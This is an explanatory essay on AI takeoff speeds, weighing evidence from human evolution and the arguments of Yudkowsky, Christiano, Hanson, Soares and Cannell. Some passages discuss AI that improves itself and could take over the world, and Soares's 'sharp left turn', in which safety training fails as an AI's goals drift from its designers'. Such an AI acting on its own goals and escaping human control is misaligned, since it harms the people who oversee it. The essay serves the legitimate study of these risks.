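# Does AI capability grow smoothly or in jumps? The evidence from human evolution, animal minds and machines

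## What counts as a jump in capability

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will progress smoothly or in jumps. Some expect each generation of systems to improve on the last by about as much as past progress suggests. Others expect that at some point a modest advance will produce a system far more capable than any before it. Both camps argue from human evolution because it is the only process that has produced a human mind so far.

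Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, and their brains still have much in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The difference in power over the world is far larger. Humans farm much of the planet's land and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and their survival in the wild depends largely on what humans do with the forests.

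*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, sets out an argument that some people make from human evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Humans are vastly more successful than their near relatives, yet little evolutionary time separates them. So evolution may have hit a sudden rise in returns near the human level, and AI research may hit one too. The review describes evolution's jump as one "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". Most of the difficulty comes from that qualification, which leaves open what exactly jumped.

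### Measuring a jump in years

In ordinary speech, any big improvement is a jump. AI Impacts uses the narrower term "discontinuity" for an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that actually passed.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the group's practice as of 2019, gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. Its example of a small one is a 2007 rise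 in the ratings of chess programs, which was worth a bit over five years of progress and is visible on the graph but well below the ten-year threshold.

On this definition, the size of a gain is not enough to show whether it is a discontinuity. If the technology had been gaining 40 units a year, the same 800-unit gain would have matched the trend. The discontinuity is also zero if a measure stays flat for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, although anyone who lived through it would surely call it a jump. This matters for fossils and stone tools, where long gaps separate the data points.

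Whether a new point counts as a jump also depends heavily on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, includes the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. The record contains eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years relative to a linear or exponential trend. A hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, fits the same ships with no discontinuity above ten years. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. To limit this problem, AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for cases where a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks with a well-established trend.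 Researchers can still disagree about this when data are sparse.

Sometimes a jump is also the start of faster growth. In 1987 a new compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been climbing by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterward it climbed by 5.7. Someone who asks whether humans were a jump might mean a single step up or the start of faster growth, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

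AI Impacts ignores the moment when something first comes into existence. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest. AI Impacts reasons that a novelty that mattered would also move some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The same caution applies to "the first language" or "the first general AI", which should count as a jump only if a broader measure also moves.

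### Three curves that people confuse

People arguing about jumps often mix up three graphs. The first plots ability against input, meaning whatever a process uses to produce ability, such as neurons, energy, generations of selection, training data or computation. The second plots ability against calendar time. The third plots real-world effect, such as offspring, money or military power, against ability.

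The three fit together. If input *I* grows with time *t*, ability *A* depends on input, and effect *E* depends on ability, then the speed at which effects grow is a product:

d*E*/d*t* = (d*E*/d*A*) × (d*A*/d*I*) × (d*I*/d*t*)

A large value in any one of the three factors makes the product large if the others are unchanged. So we can't tell from a sharp rise in effects alone whether each unit of ability began to produce more effect, each unit of input began to produce more ability, or the input increased. The same is true of human evolution, because human success is well documented but the ability of extinct species and the strength of selection on them have to be inferred. The formula also leaves out stored knowledge, because it makes effects depend only on present ability. A population that stores knowledge can keep gaining power even if its members' ability stays the same.

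The middle factor is the *cognitive return*, the gain in problem-solving ability from a given increase in input. The factor before it is the *practical return*, the gain in real-world success from a given increase in ability. Yudkowsky makes the same division for brains. A bigger brain raises an animal's fitness (its success in leaving descendants) only if it improves the animal's thinking and the better thinking improves its fitness. To show that the second step can fall short, he cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who was reputed to be one of the cleverest people who ever lived and had one child.

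Either the cognitive or the practical return can run out while the other continues. Yudkowsky imagines an animal that already thinks well enough to outwit the average deer. A larger brain would make it cleverer but would not help it catch more deer, so there would be a cognitive return but no practical one. Human heads do not seem to be at a physical size limit, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the benefit of extra brain was limited. Yudkowsky concedes that this evidence does not show how much of the limit came from cognitive returns and how much from practical ones.

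Practical returns can also jump when the underlying technology improves gradually. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until one can reach the next island, which suddenly gives the sailors access to much more land.

AI Impacts has a good reply to its own example. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under. Gunmakers who foresee this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to develop it. The new gun will be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money will hardly change, even though muzzle speed may have leapt. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. On AI Impacts' figures, they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness. The reply only works, however, if someone can see the threshold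 and invest in reaching it. AI companies can do that, at least roughly, but natural selection has no foresight, so the reply gives no reason to think that our ancestors' practical returns were smooth.

### A task of ten steps

Steep effects can occur without an island. Suppose a task has ten steps in a row, all of which must go right, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

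| Reliability per step | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 90% |

Success on the whole task rises smoothly with *p*, but much faster at high values. An extra percentage point of reliability adds a little over one point of success near 0.80 and about nine near 0.99. For an employer who pays only for finished work, a system at 0.80 is almost worthless, while one at 0.99 can nearly replace a person. The effect is larger for longer tasks. With a hundred steps, a reliability of 0.95 gives a success rate below 1 percent, 0.99 gives 37 percent, and 0.999 gives 90 percent.

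Suppose the four systems in the table came out a year apart. Progress would seem to be slowing if measured by reliability, where the gains shrink (10 points, then 5, then 4), but speeding up if measured by success on the whole task, where they grow slightly (24 points, 25, then 31). Neither trend contains a discontinuity. By AI Impacts' method, the last gain on the whole task equals about a year and a quarter of earlier progress and took a year, so it counts as a jump of only three months. But someone who tested only the systems at 0.80 and 0.99 would see success rise from 11 to 90 percent, with no results in between.

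In real tasks, errors cluster, and a capable worker notices mistakes and goes back to fix them. If the system at 0.80 could recognise every failed step and try it once more, its reliability per step would rise to 0.96 and its success on the whole task from 11 to 66 percent. Adding a single skill can therefore change results greatly without making the first attempt at each step more reliable. Whether to call that a jump in ability depends on whether self-correction counts as part of the ability or as something new, which is one reason arguments about jumps are hard to settle.

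### Fast and discontinuous are different claims

Writers on AI use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they long described it as either "fast" or "slow". These labels have caused a lot of confusion, because a process can follow its trend and still be very quick. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares it to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

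Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) models AI progress with no sudden breaks. Davidson counts takeoff from the time when AI could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the time when it could do all of them. He gives about a 15 percent chance that this takes less than a year even if progress is continuous, and about 60 percent that it takes less than five, though he warns that these probabilities are not robust. His best guess is that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as the starting point. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and perhaps a hundredfold, so the increase would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. He also takes seriously a much smaller gap, because humans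 have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which might correspond to ten times the training compute. Fivefold annual growth would close that gap in under eighteen months, with no sudden break in progress.

Most of the well-known people in this debate expect something fast. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) separates the question of whether capability will jump around the human level from the question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is close to vertical. On its reading, Yudkowsky expects both. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the world economy could come to double every few weeks or months, compared with about every two decades now. Christiano's test for a *slow* takeoff, which Davidson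 quotes in his *Takeoff speeds report*, is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth several times faster than today's.

A jump can also take a long time. Humans diverged from the other apes over millions of years, and this counts as a possible discontinuity only because evolution is usually even slower.

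Davidson distinguishes growth in what AI can do from growth in its effects on the world, which can be slower or faster. Regulation or caution might hold back a very capable system for decades. Or the delays might shorten as systems improve, so that the effects arrive in a rush. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows that steady growth in economic output can also seem sudden. If AI's output starts at 0.1 percent of the rest of the economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still, it reaches about 3 percent after five years, which a statistician could easily miss. In the tenth year alone, it adds about half the size of the original economy, although it is still doubling at the same rate.

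The human case has three competing explanations. Yudkowsky argues for a jump, in which modest changes to the brain produced a very large gain in ability, and he thinks comparable changes to an AI system could do the same. Christiano and AI Impacts have argued for gradual gains. In their view, the rise looks sudden because evolution was not selecting for most of what humans became good at, and a process aimed at those abilities from the start would have improved them steadily. The third explanation is that individual minds improved only moderately, and that humans' power came from culture, the knowledge people passed on and added to over many generations.

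## The case for a jump: modest changes to the brain produced a large gain in power

Yudkowsky was already arguing in 1998 that AI would take off sharply. "Even smooth functions turn sharp when positive feedback is added," he wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. He developed the idea ten years later in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) He returned to it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson argued the gradualist side, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano later took over that side from him.

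Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He asked what would make such a plan believable. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team unveiled the computer mouse in 1968 and tried to build tools that would help it build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later. Yudkowsky replied that brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed partly because of "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

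In *Surprised by Brains*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, a Skeptic and a Believer discuss whether brains will ever outpace natural selection. The Skeptic concedes that they might be 50 percent faster. The Believer suggests they could be a thousand times faster, and the Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like that. The Skeptic is wrong, but he would have been right at almost any earlier time. The dialogue illustrates that a long trend can break, but it gives no way to tell when.

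Yudkowsky's causal argument is roughly as follows. Human brains are not vastly bigger than chimpanzee brains, so a large gain in ability did not need vastly more hardware. Brains kept growing as they became more efficient, so extra thinking remained useful. Ability rose at least in proportion to the selection that went into it. Improved brains do not make natural selection more effective, but an AI that designs AI gets better at design as it improves. It should therefore make the same kind of gains faster and faster, unless it gets stuck at a low level of ability.

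### What a fourfold brain rules out

Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to dispute the view that every equal step up in intelligence takes several times more hardware than the step before, in which case AI would soon run out of chips. Over the roughly five million years from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominin, to *Homo sapiens*, brains grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold. He concludes that an AI could make large gains on computers that already exist. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), another post from the debate, contrasts the slow growth of hominin brains with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

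He is cautious about the fourfold figure because he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, the way its wiring processes information. He argues that if size alone had been enough, the change would have taken much less time, because strong selection can alter an organ's size quickly. Differences among living people are also weak evidence for the importance of size. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ, and childhood nutrition or parasites might explain some of that. Von Neumann's brain was less than twice the normal size, and some people have brains 25 percent larger than average and are not superintelligent.

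A further problem is that nobody has a scale for the gap in ability between a chimpanzee and a human. Suppose each doubling of brain size added one equal step of ability, which is the pattern Yudkowsky wants to exclude. A brain four times as large would then put humans two steps above chimpanzees. To exclude that pattern, we would have to know that the real gap is much more than two steps, and we can't learn that from skulls. *Hard Takeoff* allows for something close to this pattern. Perhaps, Yudkowsky writes, a human has not much more mental horsepower than a chimpanzee and wastes less of it, in which case another sixfold increase in processing power would not take an AI from human to superhuman.

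### Why brains grew when they could have shrunk

His better argument from brain size starts from the fact that an animal can use its energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else. If an extra unit of energy produced more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, selection would shift energy to the immune system until an extra unit produced about as many in either.

The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent, whether the brain then shrank would depend on how valuable more thinking was. Yudkowsky compares this to lighting. People whose rooms are already bright enough will use more efficient bulbs to get the same brightness for less money. But people who still want more light may buy so much more of it that their total bill goes up, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hominin brains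 grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that neither the cognitive return on a larger brain nor the practical return on better thinking was falling steeply.

A little algebra makes the inference more exact. Let *S* be the energy a brain uses and *e* its efficiency, so that the amount of thinking is *T* = *eS*. Let each unit of energy cost *c* in lost offspring, and suppose the benefit of thinking rises with its logarithm, as *v* ln *T*, where *v* stands for how much thinking matters in that animal's life. The best brain size is the one where the last unit of energy just pays for itself:

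*S* = *v*/*c*

If benefits grow logarithmically, making a brain more efficient does not change its optimal size. If they flatten faster than a logarithm, a more efficient brain should be smaller, and if they flatten more slowly, it should be larger. So if better algorithms made hominin brains grow, the benefits must have flattened more slowly than a logarithm. This argument is stronger than the point about fourfold size.

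However, the same formula gives a larger brain if *v* rises or *c* falls. Thinking might have become more valuable because rivals were getting cleverer, or food might have become easier to get, making a brain's energy needs easier to meet. Either change could have quadrupled the brain even with logarithmic returns. When Yudkowsky announced the report, he presented brain growth as evidence that extra brain became more valuable, probably because of better wiring, and not as direct evidence of how much intelligence extra brain adds. He also thinks it plausible that practical returns have levelled off in very recent evolutionary history, so that gains in efficiency now reduce the energy brains use instead of making them larger.

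### Ability against selection

Yudkowsky also claims that ability rose in proportion to cumulative selection, or somewhat faster. By his dates, *Australopithecus* came 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* came 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later interval should have been far longer than the earlier one.

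He raises the objection that somebody chose those three markers and nobody knows how much improvement occurred in each interval. He replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain size all look roughly linear or slightly accelerating, but admits that this is hand-waving. He puts more weight on what the world would look like if returns had fallen steeply. He suggests that chimpanzees should then have reached simple language by the time our ancestors had full grammar. Poison, for comparison, evolved in millions of species, and no single species has pulled far ahead of the others.

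A critic might answer that we don't know how strongly selection favored human-like abilities in chimpanzees, and that they may not have been under selection for language. The critic might add that our nearest competitors were other hominins, such as the Neanderthals, who came close to matching our abilities and are now extinct.

A deeper difficulty is that selection on brains probably grew stronger over time. If it was a thousand times stronger in the last 1.8 million years, growth could have been steady over time even while the returns to each unit of selection fell steeply. Yudkowsky agrees that selection grew stronger, because brains matter far more in a contest between two humans than in one between two scorpions. He does not claim that returns were rising, since the apparent acceleration in brain size may just reflect stronger selection.

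His first answer to the worry about falling returns is that stronger selection can't speed up every change. If gene B helps only an animal that already has gene A, selection for B can't start until A is common. Complicated machinery therefore takes many generations to evolve, however intense the competition, which would explain why human brains still look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains.

The other answer comes from population genetics. If carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + *s* times the average number of offspring, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 percent advantage has a 0.6 percent chance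 and takes about 8,750. The expected gain from each new mutation is its chance of spreading times its benefit, or 2*s*², so cutting the advantage to a tenth cuts the expected gain to a hundredth. If the advantages of new brain mutations had dwindled, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

This sets a minimum for the number of offspring that each mutation brought, which is the cognitive return multiplied by the practical return. The cognitive return could still have fallen if the practical return rose to make up for it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility and gives the example of sexual selection, in which everyone wants the cleverest mate and a slight edge in intelligence brings disproportionately many offspring. He thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" to get diminishing returns out of the record this way. But his own point about humans and scorpions implies that a given edge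 in intelligence was bringing more and more offspring, which is the rise in practical return that this explanation requires. The genetics shows that greater intelligence kept increasing the number of offspring, but not how much intelligence each mutation added.

### Seeing only the planet where it worked

Perhaps intelligence is almost impossible to evolve and Earth was extremely lucky. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where it did evolve, so we can infer little about the odds from its success here.

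Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to ask how such luck would look to those who had it. In one example, a crowd of lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes ten hours or more on average, and some take a hundred. A few people open all five by luck. Among them, the hundred-hour locks took no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent the usual time on either failed to finish. The successful openings are scattered across the five hours.

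If intelligence required several such hard steps, they should also be scattered across Earth's history, with hundreds of millions of years between them. If five hard steps fell at random over four and a half billion years, for example, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years would be about half a percent. The time from *Australopithecus* to us is therefore too short to be a plausible hard step, and luck of this kind barely affects the argument about humans and chimpanzees. On the same assumptions, there is only about a 5 percent chance that a particular step took less than fifty million years, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans.

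The bias matters more for earlier steps in evolution. Getting to a mouse may have been enormously unlikely, and we couldn't tell from the fact that we exist. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that such a step would stop engineers for good, since what is hard for natural selection may be easy for someone who can plan.

### Easier for engineers, but perhaps in a different order

Yudkowsky uses the wheel as an example. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, and ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the cell's energy supply, contains one. Yet almost no larger organism has wheels as body parts, because a partly formed wheel is useless and natural selection can't plan ahead for the finished one. An engineer can hold the whole design in mind. Yudkowsky concludes that every step toward intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution has a very long head start.

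Even if every stage is easier for engineers than it was for evolution, the hardest stages could still be different ones. Yudkowsky imagines that AI takes eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach ours. He would be astonished by this, because evolution took vastly longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain architecture, so he sees human intelligence as a small addition to what chimpanzees already have. If it did happen, he would guess that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* with a method that did not extend to human abilities, much as a chess program beats people at chess and can do nothing else.

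Language models learned to write essays and computer programs from human text before anyone had built a machine with the abilities of a chimpanzee. The order in which abilities evolved has been a poor guide to the order in which engineers reproduce them, so the short interval between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* is weak evidence about any particular interval in AI.

### A mind that improves itself

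The argument so far concerns brains that natural selection improved. In his last step, Yudkowsky considers a mind that improves itself, which he explains with an analogy from nuclear physics.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If all improvements are the same size, one initial improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and the total is

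1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Below 1, the sum approaches 1/(1 − *k*) and stops there. At 1 or above, it has no limit.

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

A compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code, can optimise itself. But repeating this soon stops helping, so its *k* is well below 1.

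The length of a round matters as much as *k*. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late and slowed the reaction. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares the late neutrons to improvements that have to wait for a new chip factory, which take far longer than rewriting software or renting more computers. If *k* is below 1, the result is what he calls an "intelligence fizzle". If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually in an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" requires *k* well above 1 and short rounds.

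Extra hardware might push *k* above 1, as adding bricks did in Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky notes that an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything by 1 percent is a terrible investment for a ten-million-dollar company but a great one for a billion-dollar company. In the same way, a better algorithm is worth more to a mind that runs on more computers. He sees very little way to estimate how likely extra hardware is to push *k* past that threshold.

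He therefore predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough": a self-improving mind should either stall or take off, because staying in between would require an unlikely coincidence. But this assumes that *k* stays constant. Suppose *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out. The process looks explosive at first, then slows, and ends after about 27 improvements. This is neither a stall nor a runaway, and the total gain could be very large or modest, depending on the size of each improvement.

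The fossil argument matters so much to him because the shape of the slope determines how *k* behaves. Let *W* be the total improvement work done so far and *A* the resulting ability. In the simplest case, natural selection does this work at a steady rate. Suppose a mind that improves itself does it at a rate equal to its current ability.

| How *A* depends on *W* | Growth with steady outside work | Growth when the mind does the work |
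|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of *W* | Slows sharply | Still slows sharply |
| Square root of *W* | Slows | Steady |
| Proportional to *W* | Steady | Exponential |
| Square of *W* | Speeds up | Becomes infinite in a finite time |

Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing a slope that is proportional or a bit better, which would put AI in the bottom half of the table. If the return instead follows a square root, not an especially pessimistic assumption, self-improvement produces steady progress that neither stalls nor explodes. The evidence on selection leaves the cognitive return too uncertain to exclude the square root.

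Exponential growth need not be sudden either. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that the post's own equation for self-improvement, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, has no threshold in it. At *m* = 0.02 a year the mind doubles every 35 years, and at *m* = 20 it doubles every 13 days. Yudkowsky's answer to a similar complaint was that the speeds people can react to are a tiny part of the possible range, so an AI will probably be either too slow to notice or too fast to stop. Another reader replied that AI starts out tied to human speeds, because people do the early work of improving it and the human economy builds its parts. That seems right, at least for the early stages, and it means the starting speed is not a random draw from all possible speeds. (How much AI systems now contribute to AI research is partly measurable, and the section on frontier systems gives the figures.)

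Yudkowsky also doesn't claim to know where the threshold for self-improvement lies. Natural selection produced humans without any foresight, although it may have gone through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms first, so he doubts that an AI must be a genius before it can start improving itself. At the other extreme, he argues that if many fast copies of von Neumann couldn't build a better AI, people couldn't either. His median guess is somewhere between an improved compiler and the von Neumanns. In *Hard Takeoff* he says he doesn't believe any mathematics can predict the course of a takeoff in numbers.

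### The sharp left turn

*Hard Takeoff* briefly mentions another version of the case that doesn't depend on self-improvement. The gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold, as if a machine became far more powerful once someone fitted the last gear. Yudkowsky says "lightly" because several million years is enough time for many separate adaptations to add up. He also notes that the final change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case AI development would show no such jump.

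Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) puts much more weight on the threshold. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that at some point an AI system will begin to work well in fields far from anything in its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He distinguishes it from recursive self-improvement, because humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

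Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. With enough training, a system will tend to become generally competent, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering. He sees no comparable force pulling the system's goals toward the ones its designers wanted. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but humans still invented condoms to avoid having children. Soares therefore expects safety training that worked on weaker systems to fail just as their abilities extend to new tasks. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite case, that good goals generalise further than abilities do, and attributes part of the disagreement to how much human supervision each side assumes.

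As evidence of a jump, Soares points out that humans put a sharp kink in the graphs of airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But those graphs show the effects of human ability. Human brains were much the same when the fastest way to travel was on a horse, so the kink in airspeed can't show when the brain changed. He mentions the replies that natural selection was a poor optimiser and that culture produced the gains, but chooses not to argue with them in that piece. He admits that his view is hard to test early. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels.

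### Gains that happen only once

If humans did cross a threshold, nobody may be able to cross it again. Talking and writing let people add to one another's knowledge, and an AI that learns from human writing has that advantage from the start. Yudkowsky takes this point seriously and says that the more of the Moon landing we credit to large populations and writing, the less we can credit to better brains.

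He imagines a hundred million people who share none of their thinking. Letting them share 1 percent of it might multiply their achievements far more than raising that share from 1 percent to 99. But the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had. AI systems might also copy whole skills from one to another, which people can't do. He is less convinced by the idea that humans are already fully general thinkers, since some will never understand linear algebra however long they try.

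Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans crossed some big thresholds, but "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead. It would be odd if such a young species had already found them all. This fairly answers anyone who says that jumps are over, but it doesn't show that AI will make another one. It is also hard to reconcile with his argument from self-improvement, which extends a fairly smooth slope beyond the human level. If most of the human gain came from one or two thresholds, there may have been no such slope to extend.

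### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) accepts that there was a takeoff and says that "it was us". Cannell, an engineer, describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat scaled up and trained for longer. He argues that the gain came from language, which joined separate brains into societies that could pass on knowledge, and that this can happen only once.

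Cannell also thinks there is little room for an AI to improve on the brain. Yudkowsky has said that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. Cannell answers that only exotic reversible computers could approach that minimum, and that they would have to be larger, slower or less reliable, so the gap doesn't show that the brain is badly designed. He thinks the brain is close to the best available trade-off. He also doubts that anyone will suddenly find vastly better software, because evolution and human researchers independently arrived at much the same kind of neural network.

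His estimate of speed follows from this. He puts the computation needed to train a human-level AI at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumes that each further level needs ten times more. All the high-end AI chips in the world in 2023, fewer than a million by his count, could together do about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human level takes 10²⁶ operations, training an AI one level above it would occupy all of those chips for more than a week. If it takes only 10²⁴, an AI that somehow controlled them all might climb three levels in that time.

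The stock of chips has grown enormously since, so the limit is looser now, and it applied only to takeoffs that last hours or days. In the comments, Cannell largely agreed with a reader who expected automated AI researchers to speed up the development of their successors. Another reader thought this might bring a hundredfold improvement in 6 to 12 months. A critic of Yudkowsky's fastest scenario can therefore still expect AI to change very quickly.

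Another commenter objected that if efficient brains and smooth progress rule out a leap from humans to AI, they should also have ruled out the leap from other animals to humans, whose brains Cannell describes as ordinary. Cannell distinguishes the two cases only by claiming that language was a one-time gain. Efficiency may limit how fast an AI can improve, but it doesn't explain why a leap like the human one can't happen again.

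Cannell and Yudkowsky both describe the human brain as something close to an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Cannell infers that humans without culture are "not much smarter than apes". A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's report suggests otherwise. In it, chimpanzees can pass skills directly from brain to brain, but would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

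## The case for gradual gains: evolution was not selecting for what humans became good at

Christiano agrees that humans left chimpanzees far behind in a short time, but he argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are useless at science and engineering because selection never favoured those abilities in them. The abilities may have been easy to evolve, and may seem to have appeared suddenly in humans only because evolution had not been selecting for them before.

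Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the most detailed reply to this part of the essay, calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". The skills that help a chimpanzee leave descendants overlap only partly with the skills that help humans invent things and share knowledge. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, and those changes could have gone unselected for millions of years. Selection does not favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if the group gains a lot. When an animal's circumstances change, selection can quickly change too, so an ability that brought no extra offspring may start to bring many while all the easy improvements to it remain to be made.

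*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs better and better products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions, although the products are much the same as the week before.

Christiano adds that humans also beat chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much smaller margin. If he is right, the population and range of early hominins, which depend directly on reproductive success, should have grown more smoothly than their technology.

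He also puts a limit on how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose you expect intelligence to improve smoothly, but before looking at humans you would have given a one in four chance that evolution would go for ages without selecting for technological ability and then abruptly start. Your view then gave the human leap about a 25 percent chance. A rival theory, in which intelligence naturally comes in jumps, could have given it at most a 100 percent chance, so by Bayes' rule the leap multiplies the odds in favour of the rival theory by at most four.

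The limit depends on the one-in-four figure. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) published chat log, Yudkowsky objects that theories that explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability. If the figure were one in fifty instead, the leap could multiply the odds by fifty.

### Weaker versions first

Developers earn money by making AI useful, so Christiano expects them to pursue any ability that makes it more useful as early as they can, even if the first version is slow or expensive. A slightly worse version of most things is easier to make and nearly as valuable, so somebody usually makes it first. He argues that if investors would pay a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could transform the world but not take it over. The earlier AI would have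 earned its owners enormous profits during those six months.

He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, and says there will be mediocre systems before there are great ones. In the chat log he imagines AI making the whole field's research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again after six months, and again three months after that. He expects AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are, just as he says cultural change overtook genetic change when it became equally fast.

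Since both men expect an intelligence explosion, they disagree mainly about the years before it, when Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano proposed his test for a slow takeoff to make this disagreement measurable. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins, since an economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over any four years that include it, unless it shrank in the other three. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent when he and Yudkowsky discussed the test.

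A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works through a simple case. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans do, because total output then goes from two to four times human output. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1 percent as much as humans. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff only just counts as slow, because the four-year doubling ends as the first one-year doubling begins.

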